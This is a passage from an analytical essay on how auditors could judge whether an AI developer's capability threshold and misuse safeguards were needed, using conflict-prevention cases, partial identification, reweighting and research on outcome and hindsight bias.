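Investigators can make this less of a contest between plausible stories by deciding what each piece of evidence would be worth before they look for it. Suppose an investigator gives a 50% chance to the claim that Serbia would have attacked without the UN troops. The other probabilities are invented too:

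| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order canceling an invasion because of the UN troops | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| Enough available troops near the border | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |

Process tracers call evidence like the canceled order a smoking gun. Finding it would nearly prove the claim, but failing to find it means little because few such orders survive or become public. Whether Serbia had troops available is a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible. If Serbia had no troops to spare, the claim is almost certainly false, but if it had them, it may have kept them for another purpose. Investigators who want to confirm a story tend to collect evidence that fits it. A hoop test is often easier, and it could show that the story is wrong.

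Comparable cases should pass a similar check. Bosnia's president had also asked for peacekeepers before the war there began in April 1992 and did not get a preventive force, which seems to show what Macedonia escaped. But Serbs made up almost a third of Bosnia's population and only about 2% of Macedonia's, and the Yugoslav army was still in Bosnia. Slovenia also had few Serbs, and it stayed at peace without any UN force after the Yugoslav army left in 1991, which suggests that Macedonia might have done the same. But Slovenia doesn't border Serbia. An investigator who used only one of these comparisons could conclude either that the force in Macedonia prevented a war or that it wasn't needed, so investigators should set their criteria for choosing cases before they choose any.

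The end of the mission looks like a natural experiment because the soldiers left for reasons unrelated to how dangerous Macedonia was. China vetoed the mission's renewal in February 1999, shortly after Macedonia had recognized Taiwan. Ethnic Albanian rebels began an insurgency two years later, which supporters of the mission can cite as proof that the troops had been necessary. But NATO began bombing Yugoslavia less than a month after the mandate ended, and the Kosovo war left the region with many more weapons and experienced fighters. The insurgency might have happened even if the peacekeepers had stayed, although some of the rebels crossed a border the peacekeepers had patrolled.

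The fighting in Macedonia in 2001 ended within months, after European and American mediators helped broker an agreement. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer 2020) mentions this as preventive action that benefited from fresh lessons from Kosovo. So researchers can count Macedonia as a success for prevention both when no war broke out and when a small one did. An investigator should specify the harm in advance, for example more than 1,000 deaths within a year. Otherwise, almost any outcome short of a catastrophe will count as evidence that prevention works.

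On this evidence, the mission probably made border incidents less dangerous, but nobody has shown that it stopped an invasion. It could still have been justified. If it cost $300 million and had an even chance of averting a $15 billion war, it would be justified under the cost rule from conflict prevention whenever the risk of war without it was above 4%.

### Kenya and Ukraine as contrasts

Kenya's 2007 and 2013 elections allow a comparison within one country. Violence after the December 2007 election killed more than 1,000 people. Many observers feared a repeat in March 2013, and Kenya and foreign donors worked hard to prevent it, including through court reforms and peace campaigns. The 2013 election passed with comparatively little violence.

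But Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, whose communities had fought each other after the 2007 vote, ran together in 2013. Their alliance could explain the calm even if the peace campaigns had no effect. An investigator could test this by comparing places. If the alliance caused the calm, the largest improvement should be where the two communities live side by side. If the campaigns caused it, areas that received more campaign money should be calmer, including those where the alliance changed nothing.

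The alliance may have been partly a result of the response to the 2007 violence. The International Criminal Court had charged both men over that violence, which gave them a shared reason to seek power. An auditor of an AI threshold can similarly mistake something the trigger helped cause for an independent cause. If attackers lack a dangerous skill because a developer's warning persuaded suppliers to screen orders better, the auditor shouldn't credit the suppliers alone and call the trigger needless.

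Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed that the danger was real, so nobody had to reconstruct that part of the case. US intelligence had described the coming invasion in detail, and the Biden administration had accepted the warning. Ikani calls this a warning success even though it did not stop the invasion. Anyone who judged only by outcomes would have to conclude that the response failed, although it may have reduced the damage by giving governments time to prepare sanctions and send weapons.

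The same warning did not convince the French and German governments, partly because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraq two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. The grade for reception therefore depends on the audience, so an auditor should fill in a separate grid for the company's leaders, the regulator and the public. For example, readers of the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report received different warnings from the same analysis.

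Ukraine also shows why confirmed warnings are a misleading sample. Suppose governments receive 100 correct warnings of war and prevent 60 of the wars. Only the other 40 warnings are clearly confirmed, and in all 40 cases the response failed to prevent war. Someone who studied only confirmed warnings would conclude that prevention never works.

### How far the analogy goes

Conflict analysts have far more data than auditors of AI thresholds. Forecasters who follow 190 countries get about 2,300 country-months of data a year, and wars break out, including in places where nobody tried to prevent them. Someone reconstructing the Macedonia case can therefore start with a base rate, such as the 16% of cases in which conflict followed when Mueller and Rauh's rule recommended intervening. Even with the treatment paradox, that is a much better starting point than the 50% in the invented example. An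 auditor of an AI threshold has a handful of triggers, no recorded catastrophe and no base rate. The result then depends much more on the initial estimate of the risk, so the auditor should show how the conclusion changes when that estimate is 1% or 20%.

Comparable cases without a response are scarce too, although open-weight models offer a delayed comparison. For the trigger in May 2025, the auditor can at least lay out the steps to an attack: someone with basic training asks the model for help over several weeks, gets a workable plan, obtains materials, makes the weapon and releases it. Anthropic's filters were supposed to stop the person from getting the plan. If the person could have got equally good help from an unprotected model, or would have failed in the laboratory anyway, the filters prevented little. The auditor can apply a hoop test to each of these objections, using evidence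 from other parts of the audit.

Intentions are even harder to study in AI misuse than in war. Serbia had an identifiable leadership, and an international tribunal later obtained many of its documents. The auditor doesn't know who might have misused Opus 4, and someone who gave up after a refusal has no reason to tell anyone. The nearest equivalent of a canceled invasion order would be evidence that a convicted plotter had tried the protected model and abandoned the plan because of its safeguards. The auditor could conclude little from not finding such evidence, just as with the order.

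The analysis row of the grid is much easier to check for AI than for war, at least on the question of what the model could do, because a developer can preserve a model and let others test it again years later. Historians cannot return the Yugoslav army of 1992 to the border and measure how far it would have got.

The auditor can also start sooner than scholars of conflict, who often wait decades for archives to open and then interview officials who have long known how the crisis ended. Only a few dozen people may take part in a decision about a threshold, and an auditor with the right to interview them could do so within weeks. The best time for the interviews is before the developer releases the model, when nobody can adjust their memory to fit the outcome. The auditor should ask each person which piece of evidence would change their mind.

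## Combining the evidence into a verdict

An auditor may have a retest of the model, a laboratory trial, a holdout on spam, a sample of blocked requests and a reconstructed case. None of these shows how much harm there would have been without the safeguards, but together they may rule out enough possibilities for a verdict. In this approach, which economists call partial identification, the analyst uses data and stated assumptions to confine an unknown quantity to a range. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains the method to philosophers of science, who have long debated what to do when several theories fit the same evidence.

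### Starting from the widest range

Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. Auditors of protected models have an identification problem, because even a thousand more quiet triggers would not let them estimate the risk without safeguards separately from the share of it that safeguards remove.

Suppose developers have released 20 models near some threshold. Five had no safeguards, and one of these led to serious harm. The other 15 had safeguards, and one of these led to serious harm too. Let *w* be the share of models without safeguards, *y* the share of those that led to harm, and *x* the unknown share of the protected models that would have led to harm without protection. If no model had had safeguards, the rate of harm would have been

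*R* = *wy* + (1 − *w*)*x*.

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, *R* lies between 0.25 × 0.2, or 5%, and 5% + 75%, or 80%. The width of the range is always the share of cases with an unseen outcome, here 75%. The auditor can then add assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption added to those above it | Harm rate without safeguards |
|---|---|
| None | 5% to 80% |
| Safeguards never cause harm | 10% to 80% |
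| The protected models were, on average, at least as dangerous as the others | 20% to 80% |
| Ten protected models that failed later capability tests would have done no harm | 20% to 30% |
| The protected models were exactly as dangerous as the others | 20% |

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility," conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The assumption in the last row gives an exact figure, but few people should believe that assumption, because developers add safeguards to models that seem dangerous. A random holdout would make it true by design. The fourth assumption narrows the range most, and an auditor can partly check it by repeating the tests.

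If a developer protects every model at the threshold, it has no unprotected cases, so without further assumptions the rate of harm without safeguards could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that assumption-free ranges for a treatment's effect often include zero. They always include zero when the outcome is either harm or no harm. Any claim that safeguards did or didn't help therefore depends on assumptions, which the auditor should list.

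If several studies estimate the same quantity, the true value must lie in all their ranges. In Manski's example, data from three doctors put a survival rate at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The widest range supplies the lower limit and the narrowest doesn't affect the result, so an auditor shouldn't discard a study just because it is imprecise.

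Sometimes the ranges don't overlap. Suppose a trial with written plans suggests that a model adds 2 to 4 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and a laboratory trial suggests 0 to 1 point. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that an empty overlap can refute the assumption that produced it. Here the two trials probably don't measure the same effect, unless one of them happened to draw an unusual sample, so an auditor shouldn't simply average the ranges.

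Ranges can also cover cases that a developer would never exempt from a filter, which inverse-probability weighting can't handle. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) fills in each missing outcome with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 requests, 100 of them too dangerous to exempt, and a holdout suggests that 2% of the other 9,900 are harmful. The total number of harmful requests is then between 198 and 298. This method works here because each request counts as at most one harmful case. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) also needs a limit on the outcome to get its basic range. If each of the 100 requests could cause up to $10 billion in damage, the upper limit on their total damage is $1 trillion, which is too high to be useful.

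*Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach principled but objects that researchers often report only the range, which leaves out what they know about part of the population. An auditor with good evidence that a filter stops three-quarters of spam should report that finding next to the much wider range for weapons.

### Checking a forecast of what would have happened

A developer that forecasts the risk without safeguards is like a doctor who predicts how patients would do without treatment and then treats many of them. In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) cite a review of 13 studies that made this general kind of prediction. None of the studies had tested how accurate its predictions were.

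To test a prediction about untreated patients, Keogh and van Geloven follow each patient only until treatment starts. They then use inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to untreated patients whose history made treatment more likely, so that these patients stand in for similar ones whom doctors treated. The researcher can check whether the average forecast matches the weighted outcomes, and whether patients with higher forecasts tend to fare worse. Keogh and van Geloven apply the method to liver transplants.

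An AI developer could use this weighting to check a forecast of how many accounts would send spam if none were restricted. Suppose 500 accounts show strong signs of abuse and 500 show weak ones. Without restrictions, 40% of the first group and 10% of the second would send spam, or 25% overall. Staff restrict 80% of the accounts with strong signs and 20% of those with weak signs. This leaves 100 and 400 unrestricted accounts, and 40 in each group send spam. The spam rate among unrestricted accounts is 80 out of 500, or 16%, which makes a correct forecast of 25% look much too high. To correct for this, the developer weights each unrestricted account by 1 over the share of its group left unrestricted. An account with strong signs counts as 1/0.2, or 5, and one with weak signs counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25. The weighted estimate is 40 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 250 out of 1,000, or 25%, which matches the forecast.

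The method needs enough untreated cases, and every kind of case must have had some chance of staying untreated. The records must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, with dates, because staff may restrict an account after seeing something new. An untreated case must also turn out as it would have if nobody had received treatment. This condition is doubtful for AI, because attackers would behave differently if they knew that a developer restricted no one.

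A developer that puts safeguards on every model at the threshold doesn't meet the method's basic requirement, because it has no untreated models. It can still use the method to test its forecasts about spam or fraud by individual accounts, but the auditor has to go back to ranges for the threshold itself.

### A worked audit

In this example with invented numbers, an auditor reviews a trigger for a model that might help people build a weapon. From blocked requests and other records, the auditor concludes that people would make between 0.1 and 2 serious attempts a year with the unprotected model. Trials with the safeguards off suggest that the model adds 1 to 4 percentage points to the chance that an attempt succeeds. The added risk is therefore between 0.001 (0.1 × 0.01) and 0.08 (2 × 0.04) expected successes a year.

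The response cost $50 million and was half effective, and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. By the cost rule from conflict prevention, the response was worthwhile above a risk of $50 million / (0.5 × $10 billion), or 0.01. The range includes this cutoff, so the verdict is undetermined. The auditor can still work out which further study would settle it:

| Result of a further study | Added risk per year | Was the response worth its cost? |
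|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.001 to 0.08 | Undetermined |
| At most 0.2 attempts a year | 0.001 to 0.008 | No, a false alarm |
| More than 1 attempt a year | More than 0.01, up to 0.08 | Yes |
| The model adds only 1 point | 0.001 to 0.02 | Undetermined |
| The model adds 4 points | 0.004 to 0.08 | Undetermined |

Finding that the model's effect is anywhere between 1 and 4 points cannot settle this case alone, so the auditor should spend the remaining budget on counting attempts, even though another capability trial would be easier to arrange.

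It is difficult to show that there would be at most 0.2 attempts a year. One year of records without an attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three a year. Lowering that limit to 0.2 would take 15 years without an attempt, so the auditor would have to rely partly on police records from before the model existed. The auditor can't tell from those records whether the model would have led new people to try. Logs from after the trigger leave out people whom the safeguards deterred. If the logs support a limit of 0.2 but publicity about the safeguards had put off three out of four attackers, the limit without safeguards is 0.8 attempts a year. The top of the range is then 0.032, and the verdict is undetermined again.

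The false-alarm verdict also depends on the cutoff. If the response was 90% effective instead of 50%, the cutoff falls to about 0.0056, within the range of 0.001 to 0.008. The verdict holds only if the response was less than 62.5% effective. An auditor who is unsure of the effectiveness should publish the 62.5% limit with the verdict.

Manski calls conclusions that hide such dependence "incredible certitude". One variety is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. In this example, a developer could assume two attempts a year and report a risk of 8%, while a critic could assume 0.1 attempts a year and report 0.1%. Both calculations would be correct, but readers would learn little from either without the other's assumptions.

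### Five possible verdicts

The cost rule shows whether a response was worthwhile at a given level of risk. To judge the threshold, the auditor also needs dates:

| Verdict | When to reach it |
|---|---|
| Too early | The whole range stayed below the cutoff for as long as the developer could safely have waited |
| About right | The whole range rose above the cutoff before a later trigger could have brought in safeguards, and the safeguards were ready in time |
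| Too late | The whole range was above the cutoff before the safeguards were working |
| Wrong ability measured | The danger came mainly from an ability that the threshold did not cover |
| Undetermined | The range includes the cutoff at the dates that matter |

Suppose a developer triggers its threshold in January and needs three months to install safeguards. Its next chance to trigger the threshold would have been in March. Triggering in January puts the safeguards in place in April, while waiting until March would have delayed them until June. If the risk passes the cutoff in May, the January trigger was about right, even though the model was not yet dangerous when the developer acted. If the risk passes the cutoff only in August, or never, the trigger was too early.

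The verdict "wrong ability measured" can apply alongside a verdict on timing. For example, suppose a threshold for breaking into well-defended networks did not cover the danger of cheap attacks on weak ones. The filters triggered by crossing it might still stop those attacks, in which case the response was useful even though the threshold needs rewriting.

The auditor should judge the developer's decision separately from the threshold. The auditor should judge the decision only on what people knew or could have found out at the time, but should judge the threshold using everything learned since, including from retests. If a retest of Opus 4 with better methods showed that the model could not have helped a novice, that would be a reason to raise the threshold for later models, but it would not show that Anthropic was unreasonable to act in May 2025.

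The public evidence does not settle whether Opus 4 needed its new safeguards. The laboratory trial does not rule out a substantial effect. The search of contractor transcripts found nothing, but that result is still compatible with up to 6 attackers in 100,000 people, which is far too loose a limit on the number of attempts.

### Acting on an undetermined verdict

Even if the auditor can't reach a verdict, the developer has to decide whether to keep its safeguards. Someone willing to assign probabilities to the whole range can compare the average risk with the cutoff. Manski describes two other rules for people who aren't willing to assign them.

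The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. In the worked audit, the worst case is a risk of 0.08. At that risk, the expected loss is $800 million without the response and $450 million with it, including the cost of responding, so the developer should respond.

The minimax-regret rule instead selects the option that could fall short of the best choice by the least. If the risk is really 0.001, responding costs $50 million and averts an expected loss of $5 million, so the regret is $45 million. If the risk is 0.08, not responding saves $50 million but fails to avert an expected loss of $400 million, so the regret is $350 million. The developer should again respond, because the largest possible regret from responding is smaller. With these costs, the rule is equivalent to responding when the middle of the range is above the cutoff of 0.01. For a range of 0.001 to 0.015, the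 developer would respond under maximin, because the top is above the cutoff, but not under minimax regret, because the middle is 0.008.

Manski objects to using a significance test to make such choices. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% to 20% chance of a miss, however serious each error would be. A developer that removes safeguards because a trial found "no significant uplift" is following this convention, although in the worked audit the largest regret from a miss is almost eight times the largest regret from a false alarm.

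If a decision-maker can treat some of a population and not the rest, minimax regret favors splitting it. With the figures above, the developer would protect 89% of its users. Manski's model assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. That may be roughly true of some mild abuse, but attackers who wanted to build a weapon would look for an account in the unprotected 11%.

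### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result, even when they have all the information the decision-maker had. Psychologists call this outcome bias. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician recommended heart surgery that would relieve pain and lengthen life but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the patient had died.

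Across all cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the pairs and the failed one higher in 9.3%. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

This was a small study, but the result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the surgery case. Evaluations of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between success and failure, and by 0.64 even among people who said that outcomes should not matter.

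Knowing the outcome can bias experts' judgments too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10. They gave an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, although the case descriptions differed only in their final sentence.

Baron and Hershey also found that people consider what would have happened under the other choice. In one example, a man took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Reviewers who learn that a rival released a similar model without safeguards and nothing happened may likewise rate a trigger lower. The rival's experience is evidence about the risk, unlike the result of a gamble with known odds, but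 reviewers may give it too much weight.

Hindsight bias instead changes how likely the event seems to have been. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes experiments in which people read about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some also read that one of the four had happened. In all 24 comparisons, those people gave the reported outcome a higher chance than people who had read no outcome. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4.

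The reported ending also changed which facts people thought were important. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats. After a disaster, investigators might similarly focus on one evaluator's worried message that nobody had found striking before.

The evidence for hindsight bias in this kind of experiment is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications. One, with 890 people, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed. One of the failures, the Brazilian study *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people and an effect of 0.12 when it combined all comparisons. The two failures may share the same data, because their summaries are nearly identical and both studies looked at depressive symptoms. Outcome bias has stronger support, so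 an auditor should worry about it more.

In Fischhoff's experiments, an outcome influenced people's judgments more when it had seemed less likely. A catastrophe would therefore probably distort reviewers' judgment more than a quiet year. But near a cutoff, even a small distortion can change the verdict. If a reviewer would have put the risk at 1.2% but says 0.9% after hearing that nothing happened, the estimate falls below a 1% cutoff.

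### Reviewing the file blind

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome achieves little. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, the average difference was still 9.2 points. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), the bias arises when people don't realize how much observing an event has changed their view of the world. They can't easily correct for a change they haven't noticed. Hiding the outcome from reviewers, as Fischhoff did with some of his participants, is more reliable.

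For a capability threshold, someone other than the reviewers should first remove from the file everything dated after the trigger. The reviewers then write down their ranges for the number of attempts and the model's effect, and give a verdict on the decision. Next they see the later retests and trials, and give a verdict on the threshold. They learn only at the end whether any harm followed. The auditor publishes the answers from every stage so readers can see what changed each reviewer's mind.

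Blinding is harder for a famous trigger, because reviewers will know that no catastrophe followed. The auditor can disguise the company, model and date, mix the file with invented ones, and ask reviewers afterwards which case they thought they were reading. Estimates that evaluators wrote down before the release are also blind, because the outcome hadn't happened yet. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* describes a medical course that hides the ending of each case from the students and from the experts who discuss it. The course shows that blinding is practical, but it doesn't test whether blind reviewers reach better verdicts.

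An auditor could measure the bias with the design used in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), in which anesthesiologists reviewed matched versions of 21 cases that differed only in how severe the injury was. Half the auditor's reviewers would get a file with a harmful ending, and the other half would get the same file with a harmless one. The auditor would need about 27 reviewers in each half to detect an effect of 0.77 standard deviations, the smaller figure from Aiyer and colleagues. Most audits will have far fewer, so they should rely on blinding to prevent the bias instead of trying to measure it and correct for it.

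Reviewers may still learn something from the outcome. Baron and Hershey accept that results can legitimately change beliefs about probabilities in similar cases, and the auditor can calculate how large the change should be. In the earlier example with safeguards that remove 90% of the risk, ten quiet triggers justified raising the chance that a threshold was needless from 50% to 52%. A reviewer who goes from 50% to 80% on the same evidence should have to explain what else in the record supports the larger change.
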